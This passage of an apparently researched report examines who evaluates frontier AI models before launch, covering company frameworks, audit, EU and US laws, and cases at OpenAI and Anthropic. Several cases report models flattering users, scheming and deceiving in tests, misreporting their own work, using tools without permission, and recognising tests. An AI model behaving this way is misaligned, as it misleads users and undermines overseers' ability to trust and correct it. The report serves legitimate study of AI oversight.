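| Google DeepMind, framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Internal and sometimes external experts; results go to a "governance function" | That function, for models at a set capability level | Unspecified | Which body or person decides |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) and state agreements (October 2025) | OpenAI staff; results go to the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or his delegate | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | Minimum time for testing; whether the committee has used its power |
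| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025), changed by 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | Anthropic staff, with outside review of some Risk Reports; the board and trust receive briefings | Under 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; Anthropic describes its later governance commitments as similar | The board, through its general powers | What happens if the two deciders disagree |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Microsoft staff; results go to AI governance executives | Those executives or their delegates | More senior management and the board | How far evaluators are from product teams |
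| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) | An evaluation team; results go to the model team's senior vice-president, the security chief and lawyers | Senior leadership | The chief executive and the board | What happens if the recipients disagree |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Meta staff and outside experts; results go to senior leaders | Senior leaders | Zuckerberg | Evaluators' pay and reporting line |
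| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) and model card (2026) | xAI staff and outside evaluators | Unspecified | Unspecified | Almost the whole chain of decision |

A company's board can normally overrule or dismiss its chief executive regardless of the safety framework, so the fourth column partly reflects ordinary company law. OpenAI's committee also has explicit power to halt a model under the company's agreement with the states. None of these companies gives its evaluators a veto.

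### An internal audit function

To use its power well, a board must know whether the process below it works. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes that AI companies create an internal audit team, the third line of the three lines model, to check this for the board.

Schuett argues that auditors could identify risk practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett also cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These studies are limited evidence that audit causes the improvements, because well-run companies may invest more in audit and would have had fewer problems anyway.

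Two years later, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) described three options for what auditors could examine: the model itself, the systems around it (such as security and monitoring), or the way the company makes decisions, including who can override a release check. Testing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it costs the most and delays launches, and the results go out of date quickly. Auditing decision-making is cheaper, and the findings stay current longer because reporting lines change less often than models.

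Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so more than three come out between annual audits. An annual audit therefore can't check each model before launch, but it can check whether the company followed its own launch process for all of them and whether evaluators got the time they asked for.

Companies could staff the function in three ways:

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
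|---|---|---|
| Employees | Fewer people outside the company see its secrets | Auditors' careers depend on the company |
| An outside firm | More distance from management | Sensitive information leaves the company |
| An employed head of audit with outside specialists | Outsiders bring skill and credibility, and access can vary with the task | The head of audit still works inside the company |

Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement because it lets the head of audit decide how much each outsider needs to see. A specialist in board governance might need only meeting minutes and interviews, while someone checking a dangerous-capability test would need the model and its logs. This is a sensible compromise, but it makes the head of audit's independence especially important.

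The most serious objection is that management can capture internal audit, a danger Schuett acknowledges. A chief executive can soften audit reports without censoring them, by influencing the audit budget, praising auditors who are "constructive", or offering one of them a better job in the business. If directors also rely on the chief executive for most of what they know, they may not notice that the reports have become gentler. This risk is probably greater at a company whose founder chose the directors.

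The board's control over who heads internal audit gives some protection, and professional standards call for outsiders to assess an audit function at least every five years. But these safeguards make internal audit depend on the board instead of management, so if the board is weak, its auditors will be too.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

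Signatories must test a model for systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm, and must also have qualified independent outsiders evaluate those risks. A company can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early, for example with a public call, and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

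Both exceptions are reasonable, and both depend on the company's own judgement of whether two models are similar or whether an applicant is qualified. The second exception could matter a lot because there are so few capable evaluators. It also gives a company little reason to help new evaluators qualify, since a shortage can excuse it from having an evaluator.

Gomez and colleagues explain that commitment 8 of the code also requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company's risk management is adequate. The code mentions a head of internal audit as an option but lets companies organise this differently. This requirement makes the code the strongest outside pressure on AI companies to create the function Schuett proposed.

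A signatory may launch only if it finds the model's systemic risks acceptable. It sends a report to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time of release, and doesn't have to wait for approval. After a launch, the Commission can evaluate the model and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The fine for disobeying can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

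The European Commission, which doesn't profit from a launch, has the authority to remove a dangerous chatbot from the European market. But it will usually act late, because the law doesn't hold a model back while officials examine it. If thousands of people have already downloaded a model's weights, the Commission can't retrieve those copies.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company uses test results when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also cover the company's use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved. Lawmakers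 removed a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill.

The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. For companies with billions in revenue, the publicity might hurt more than the penalty. The law also gives companies a reason to be cautious about making commitments, since they can be penalized for breaking them. Anthropic says in its scaling policy that it handles requirements like California's in separate compliance frameworks, so not every promise in the scaling policy is necessarily enforceable under SB 53.

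The law's whistleblower protections may be more useful to in-house evaluators. They cover employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A company may not punish these employees for telling the authorities, or a colleague with power to investigate, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel, keep employees who use it informed, and report to their directors every quarter. Such a channel might have helped the Boeing delegates who were afraid to speak up.

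New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Although this wouldn't have created a licensing system, an evaluator's warning of such a risk would also have been a warning that the launch was illegal. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

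Illinois has gone further on independence. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an annual outside audit of catastrophic risks from 2028. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. If Illinois applies the independence requirement strictly, it could rule out evaluators who also sell data or consulting to AI companies. However, annual outside audits have the same trouble keeping up with launches as annual internal audits.

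### Licensed verification organisations

Several states and members of Congress want to create a recognised profession of AI checkers through independent verification organisations (IVOs). These licensed bodies of experts would test whether AI systems meet set criteria. Licensing could address shopping for lenient evaluators, since an IVO that passed every system could lose its licence.

California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets organisations apply to a state agency to be designated independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods. AI companies don't have to hire an IVO. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut will approve up to five IVOs in a pilot programme, and Virginia is studying the idea. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence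 or its methods became obsolete.

In Connecticut, a company that volunteers for verification and passes can use the result as evidence in a civil lawsuit. This could attract companies that would otherwise avoid outside testing, but it also gives them a reason to choose the most lenient of the five organisations. The state will therefore have to monitor the verifiers as well as the models.

Kalkar and colleagues propose rules that would make an IVO hard for companies to influence. Before testing, the IVO would record its question, its methods and the exact version of the system. If the company refused to provide some information, the company would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. If evidence was still missing, the IVO could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so the company couldn't pass by withholding data. The IVO would publish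 the result of every evaluation and its limits. A different IVO, paid from a common fund, could review disputed findings.

These rules would make it harder to drop an expensive test quietly or hide an unfavourable result. Kalkar and colleagues also insist that a finding apply only to the version and use that the IVO tested. This is correct in principle but could require a lot of retesting when companies update their models every few weeks.

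Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that promote or carry out AI evaluation, so they have an interest in a larger market for it, but they admit that the profession isn't ready. Few people are qualified, many of them have close social ties to the AI companies, and there are no settled standards for judging a model or a verifier. They also object that most of the bills concentrate on catastrophic risks and neglect everyday harms, such as unfair treatment of job applicants. Covering those harms too would help more people, but the few evaluators who can test for biological weapons might have less time to do it.

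### The bills before Congress and the dispute over licences

Members of Congress have proposed two federal versions. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have IVOs audit frontier developers twice a year for catastrophic risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, would license the IVOs. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would also require an assessment every six months, from IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

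The June draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. Without such protection, a small non-profit might not dare to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But fear of lawsuits helps keep financial auditors honest with their largest clients. If Congress removes that fear for IVOs, the licensing body will have to catch careless IVOs itself.

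In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because its wording was not precise enough.

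There are reasonable objections to licensing evaluators. If a government writes detailed requirements now, while evaluation methods are still immature, it might lock in bad ones. It could also exclude small research groups that are good at finding faults but struggle with paperwork, or favour evaluators who share its politics. But without a licence or some other supervision, a company can choose an inexperienced or friendly evaluator and truthfully tell the public that an outsider tested its model. A registration system with few entry requirements, random re-checks and the power to remove bad evaluators might avoid the worst of these problems. The Gujarat experiment supports re-checking evaluators more directly than licensing them.

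Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model, but only if it shows a court that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues report that the draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. They describe no comparable power in the two federal bills or the state laws on verification.

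| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Independent evaluation | Who can stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; the code is voluntary | Required of signatories, with exceptions | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, usually after release |
| California SB 53 | In force | Companies disclose whether they used it | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Companies disclose whether they used it | Nobody |
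| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | Annual audit | No such power described |
| California SB 813 | Enacted | Voluntary | No such power described |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Twice a year, by licensed IVOs | No such power described |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced | Twice a year, by licensed IVOs | No such power described |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked; under revision | By evaluators without a licence | The government, if it convinces a court |

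Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove that a model is dangerous, even though the company knows the model best. This resembles the American drug law of 1938, under which a company could sell a new drug unless the government objected in time. The word "imminent" in the draft makes the danger even harder to prove. An evaluator might show that a model gives a competent biologist most of what he needs to make a weapon, but not know whether any such person will try this year, so a court could accept all her evidence and still let the launch go ahead.

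Requiring approval before every launch would reverse that burden but would delay launches. In the 1980s, the FDA's slow reviews kept useful drugs from patients, and AI regulators would start with fewer trained reviewers and less agreement on what to test than the FDA had. Congress could limit the delay by requiring approval only for models above a dangerous capability level and giving the reviewer a fixed number of weeks to decide. Someone other than the developer would have to measure whether a model had reached that level, because developers would have a reason to find that their models fell just short.

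## Reports of AI launches: warnings, deadlines and who prevailed

Until a law requires approval, an evaluator's warning stops an AI launch only if someone at the company decides it should. The public knows about a few of these decisions from documents the companies published and from employees who talked to journalists, often anonymously. Anonymous accounts are harder to check, but companies rarely publish documents showing that they ignored their own evaluators.

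### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. The two companies had a joint safety board that was supposed to review such releases first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had gone ahead without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to prevent a wider rollout once it found out. He was repeating what colleagues had told him. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that it had used the early GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

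According to *The Optimist*, journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 book about Sam Altman, OpenAI's directors didn't know about the test either until an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting.

Nobody told the safety board there was something to evaluate, so it was in the same position as the FAA officials who hadn't heard about the MCAS redesign. A company can fix this by holding every checkpoint back from users until the evaluators sign off on it, as a drug factory holds a batch. Forgetting to tell the evaluators then delays the launch instead of speeding it up.

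### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, the *Washington Post* reported, citing three unnamed people, that OpenAI's leaders had set the date and that safety staff felt pressured to rush through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. The company had sent invitations to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the team responsible for the tests, also unnamed, confirmed that they took one week. That person thought the testing had been sufficient but said this wasn't the best way to do it.

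The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2024 that the testing period lasted nine days and that staff worked 20 hours a day without time to check their results. Its unnamed sources said a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasiveness. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4o, published in August, rated the model's persuasion risk as medium, a level at which the company's rules allowed release. OpenAI told the *Post* that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

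Neither report describes a formal recommendation against the launch. The staff complained that they couldn't find out enough to make one. A veto would have helped them only if they had been willing to block the launch over unfinished tests after the guests had been invited.

Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on controlling future, more powerful AI, resigned that same week. The technology news site TNW quotes his public complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He spoke under his own name and had held a senior position at the company, but he was describing its priorities in general, not the GPT-4o tests.

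### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's tests, that the company now gave staff and outside evaluators days for work that had once taken months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper also reported a concern that evaluators often tested earlier checkpoints rather than the released version. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

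When o3 came out, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote that it had evaluated the model in a relatively short time with simple supporting software, and that it expected that more effort would bring out higher performance.

OpenAI later gave its own account of outside testing in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety. The longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to o3 before release was "more than two weeks", and the next option on the survey was more than three. Evaluators received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates. OpenAI said it paid some private consultants but never made payment depend on their findings. Evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release results, and the company had the final say over what went into its own safety document. In the same survey, xAI said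 it had commissioned no such outside tests for the model in question.

These figures don't contradict the newspaper's, because the survey asked only about the longest testing period. One tester could have had five days while another had sixteen.

OpenAI's argument about efficiency is reasonable, but the gain would have to be very large. Suppose that finding a particular dangerous capability takes testers two months on average, and that they are equally likely to find it on any given day. The chance of finding it within *t* days is then

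1 − e^(−*t*/60)

The chance is 95% with six months of testing, 30% with three weeks and 11% with one week. To reach 95% in one week, the testers would have to work about 26 times as fast. Automation might make that possible for questions somebody has already written down, but this is much less likely for capabilities nobody thought to ask about, which are probably the ones that took two months to emerge.

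### The update that flattered users

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened, and is unusually frank for a company document. The update combined several changes that had each looked good when tested alone. One rewarded the model during post-training for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

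Before the launch, the company had four sorts of evidence:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users.
- A trial in which a small number of users received the new version suggested that they liked it.
- Staff who spent time talking to the model had mixed feelings. Some worried about its changed tone and style, and some said it felt slightly off.

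No test in OpenAI's launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems. None of the hands-on testers named it either. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few testers' impressions, and it launched the update because users in the trial had liked it. OpenAI doesn't identify who made the decision or say how long the testers had.

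By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It said the launch was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to its testers. The developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the results of automated tests and user trials outweigh the judgment of the people who had talked to the model.

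### What would have changed the result?

Moving the testers further from the training team probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers, so they were not strongly independent, yet they were the only people who noticed anything. Outsiders who knew the old version less well might have missed the change in tone.

More technical independence would have helped. The update had trained the model on thumbs-up ratings, and the user trial also used thumbs-up ratings as one of its measures, so even a very large trial would have had the same bias. Suppose 10,000 users compare the two versions and 55% prefer the flattering one. The standard error is half a percentage point, so the result is ten standard errors from an even split. The company could be practically certain that users prefer the new version but would have learned nothing about whether it is good for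 them.

A veto for the testers is harder to justify. They had only a vague unease, which testers may also feel about many updates that turn out fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault of this kind, and testers feel something is off with 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. An update that feels off then has a 23% chance of being bad, and blocking every such update would stop more than three good ones for each bad one. But a 23% chance easily justifies a delay of a few days to find out what is bothering the testers, so a right to pause a launch and order a specific test would have suited them better than a right to cancel it.

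A better test would most likely have caught the problem. For example, evaluators could give the model the same business plan twice, once from a user who loves it and once from a user who has doubts, and count how often the model agrees with both. Such a test needs few resources and could have run overnight. But OpenAI would also have had to let a bad result block the launch. It already had tests for hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and deception, but used them mainly to track progress rather than to block launches. The test would also have caught only sycophancy. The company would again depend on a tester noticing something odd, and a manager willing to delay the launch, to catch the next fault that nobody has thought of.

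OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is people's impressions and user trials look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. The company concluded that no launch is small; it had expected the April update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance.

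### Warnings that counted

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to release an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4, either to the public or inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's test scenarios. Anthropic reported this advice in May 2025 in the model's system card, the document that accompanies a release. It explained that the checkpoint had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions, partly because staff had accidentally left a set of examples out of its training. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing the final version.

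Anthropic could easily accept this warning without giving up the launch, because Apollo objected to a checkpoint that the company wasn't going to ship anyway. The same advice about the final checkpoint, three days before release, would have been much harder to follow. Readers had to trust the company on the most important point, that the released version was better, because the evidence for it came mainly from Anthropic's own work.

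In spring 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos to the general public because of the risk to cybersecurity, and offered it only to approved organisations. No report describes evaluators having to persuade reluctant managers, and their findings about the model's abilities seem to have been enough to prompt the decision. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that the public was still relying on the discretion of a few executives. That is fair, and the decision also had commercial benefits. A company can charge selected customers for a powerful model, and announcing that the model is too dangerous to sell freely is good advertising. Still, withholding a finished product from most of the market costs money, and Anthropic had no legal duty to do it.

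OpenAI faced a similar choice in September 2026. It released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna about three weeks later, as Gangwar (2026) recounts in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but on 28 September the company announced that it would not release the model.

The *Wall Street Journal*'s account, Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), rests largely on an interview with Saachi Jain, who now heads safety systems at OpenAI. Researchers had raised concerns during internal tests. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks alone, but it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. In a statement that Kobie (2026) quotes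 in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain described the decision as a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and keeping it from giving up at the first obstacle. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, writes for the Associated Press that OpenAI was delaying the model, while Zeff reports that the company had dropped it and was working on later ones.

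OpenAI appears to have kept its May 2025 promise that deception would block a launch. The evaluators also had a much stronger case than those who had found GPT-4o slightly off, because they could name two faults and show that the previous model did better on the same measures.

Circumstances also helped the evaluators. OpenAI's agents had caused a series of incidents that summer, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week before the announcement, OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models, and AI executives were due at the White House the day after it. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers weren't waiting for something new. Beaumont quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but a company may find it easier to enforce its bar when holding a model back does it little harm. A better test of the evaluators'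 influence would be a decision about a flagship model when a rival is about to launch and there has been no recent scandal.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Six days later, the company added an explanation of which alignment tests it had built after training and how one of them related to the model's training. Before then, readers couldn't easily tell how far the model's training had prepared it for the tests. The company also added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

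### Evaluators without a settled place

Evaluators need a reporting line that lasts longer than one launch. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told TNW that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

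If that is accurate, the evaluators had some managerial independence, because they answered to a safety executive rather than to product managers. But OpenAI has reorganised this work often. TNW lists three teams that were closed: the one Leike had led, in May 2024; one on readiness for advanced AI, that October, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned; and a third in February 2026, after 16 months. Some of these changes may have been sensible, but together they mean that an evaluator planning an unwelcome report can't count on having the same manager or team by the time the report is finished.

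### The dismissals at OpenAI

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. The company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, a brief based on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. The dismissal came within weeks of her objections, which is suspicious but doesn't establish why she was dismissed.

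A larger dispute followed around 1 October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI said in a public statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the investigation (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over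 AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI has not published its evidence, but employers often have legal reasons for keeping such details private, so this proves little about whether its account is true.

The researchers replied in a signed letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), and in separate posts. Their cases differ:

| Researcher | The reason or allegation, as the researcher reports it | The researcher's answer |
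|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, orally, that it was because of how he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing the rules for an unprecedented investigation |
| Wang | She had access to an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes |
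| Balesni | No specific reason; he believes that he put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, and kept his managers informed |

All three deny leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's newest models were to monitor. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may deal with outside evaluators, and to keep its promise to let those evaluators work inside the company.

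It isn't possible to tell from this who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and outside evaluators would get less access if it couldn't. Wang's case may have nothing to do with evaluation. But the evaluators who kept their jobs know no more than the public does about what counted as grounds for dismissal. In IESBA's terms, perceived pressure is enough to create a threat of intimidation. A careful employee who doesn't know which message to METR might end her career will send fewer messages, even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for all three dismissals.

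Two measures would reduce this effect without protecting people who really leak. The company could write down in advance what staff may share with an outside evaluator. A committee of directors, or someone else outside management, could also review any dismissal of an evaluator and state publicly whether the evidence supported it.

### Legal protection for lab employees

American employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, so an evaluator fired after giving a warning needs a specific law to protect her. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect employees who report lawbreaking. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that these laws did little for the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who asked for a "right to warn" in 2024, because the risks they feared weren't illegal yet.

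The threat of losing money can also keep people quiet. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company wanted him to promise never to criticise it. He refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. An evaluator who needed the money might well have signed. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on these agreements, so publicity rather than the law protected Kokotajlo.

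California's SB 53 improves on this by covering reports of catastrophic danger even when nobody has broken a law. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed whom the law protects. In-house evaluators should still qualify, but an engineer on the training team who happens to find the same fault may not.

These cases show gaps in the law even for evaluators. METR is neither a public authority nor a colleague, so the law would probably not have covered the conversations that Korbak believes led to his dismissal. An objection to erotica or flattery is unlikely to count as a warning of catastrophic risk. The employee also has to connect the dismissal to the warning. California's general whistleblower law helps a good deal with this, but only if the report was protected. Once the employee shows that the report contributed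 to her dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

In the European Union, general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Congress has been considering a federal law that would protect people who report violations or serious dangers from AI. Sayidali and colleagues want the law to go further than current proposals.

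Any such law works slowly. A court may restore an evaluator's job or salary two years after the launch she warned about. This protection is useful because it makes speaking up less risky, but it does not delay the release. A delay still requires someone with stop authority to heed her warning the week she gives it.

### How much these accounts can support

| Case | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
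| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | A named former employee, later confirmed by Microsoft | Launched without review |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Unnamed staff; OpenAI disputes that it cut corners | Launched on the planned date |
| o3, April 2025 | Unnamed staff and testers; METR and OpenAI on the record | Launched after short tests |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI's own account | Launched, then withdrawn |
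| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic's system card | Retrained, then launched |
| Claude Mythos, spring 2026 | Anthropic's public decision | Restricted to approved organisations |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A named OpenAI executive | Not released as planned |

Reports of overruled warnings come mostly from unhappy employees, while reports of heeded warnings come mostly from the companies. Both groups have reasons to talk about some launches and not others. Nobody has a reason to call a journalist about a rushed test that found nothing before an uneventful launch, or about an evaluator's objection that a manager quietly accepted. Counting the reported cases therefore can't establish that warnings succeed about half the time. OpenAI also appears more often than its rivals, perhaps because it has worse practices, more talkative staff or more reporters watching it.

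Reported test periods are hard to compare. "One week" may describe one team's work on one set of tests, while "more than two weeks" is the longest that any outsider had access. Neither figure accounts for how many people were testing or whether they had the final checkpoint. Two newspapers that each cite several unnamed people may have talked to some of the same ones, so their articles aren't always independent evidence.

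A short test also doesn't show that a longer one would have changed the decision. The FDA deadline studies had the same problem, even with far better data. In the sycophancy case, another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same good scores.

Companies could answer many of these questions by publishing one page for each launch, giving the date evaluators received the final checkpoint, the tests they planned and the ones they finished, what they recommended, and the name of the person who made the decision. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update is the fullest that any lab has published about a launch that went wrong, but it omits the date evaluators received the final checkpoint and the name of the person who made the decision.

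## What outside evaluators reported from inside AI labs

Outside evaluators can be too late even if they receive the final checkpoint in good time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, argues that they should start much earlier and work inside the company.

A company's own staff often use a new model long before the public does. A model that schemes, meaning that it covertly works against its developers, could do serious damage in that period, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. Many risks depend as much on the company as on the model. An outsider who receives only a checkpoint can't find out whether the company monitors every use of the model or how staff respond to alarms. Models can sometimes recognise a test, so good behaviour during an evaluation may not carry over to ordinary work.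 Apollo argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

In the imaginary launch of 1 October, the evaluators got their first checkpoint on 5 September. If the company's engineers had been using earlier checkpoints since 1 July, the evaluators would have had no access to the model for the first 66 of the 92 days of internal use before the launch.

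Apollo has an interest in this argument because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about internal use is valid regardless. The company still needs someone to test the final checkpoint, because an evaluator who spent July and August inside the company would not know about the extra training on 18 September.

### The promises of September 2026

That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) quotes the pledge. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes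 place inside banks.

Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that companies pledged in the Accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is much weaker than a promise of employee-like access, because a company could arguably keep it by hiring one outside group for one narrow test.

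### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. The team's six members received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions of sensitive information. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

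OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each evaluator gets the internal access its agreed task requires, which may include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The evaluators publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator and company | Task | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
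|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks from the company's models and practices | Close to an employee's | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
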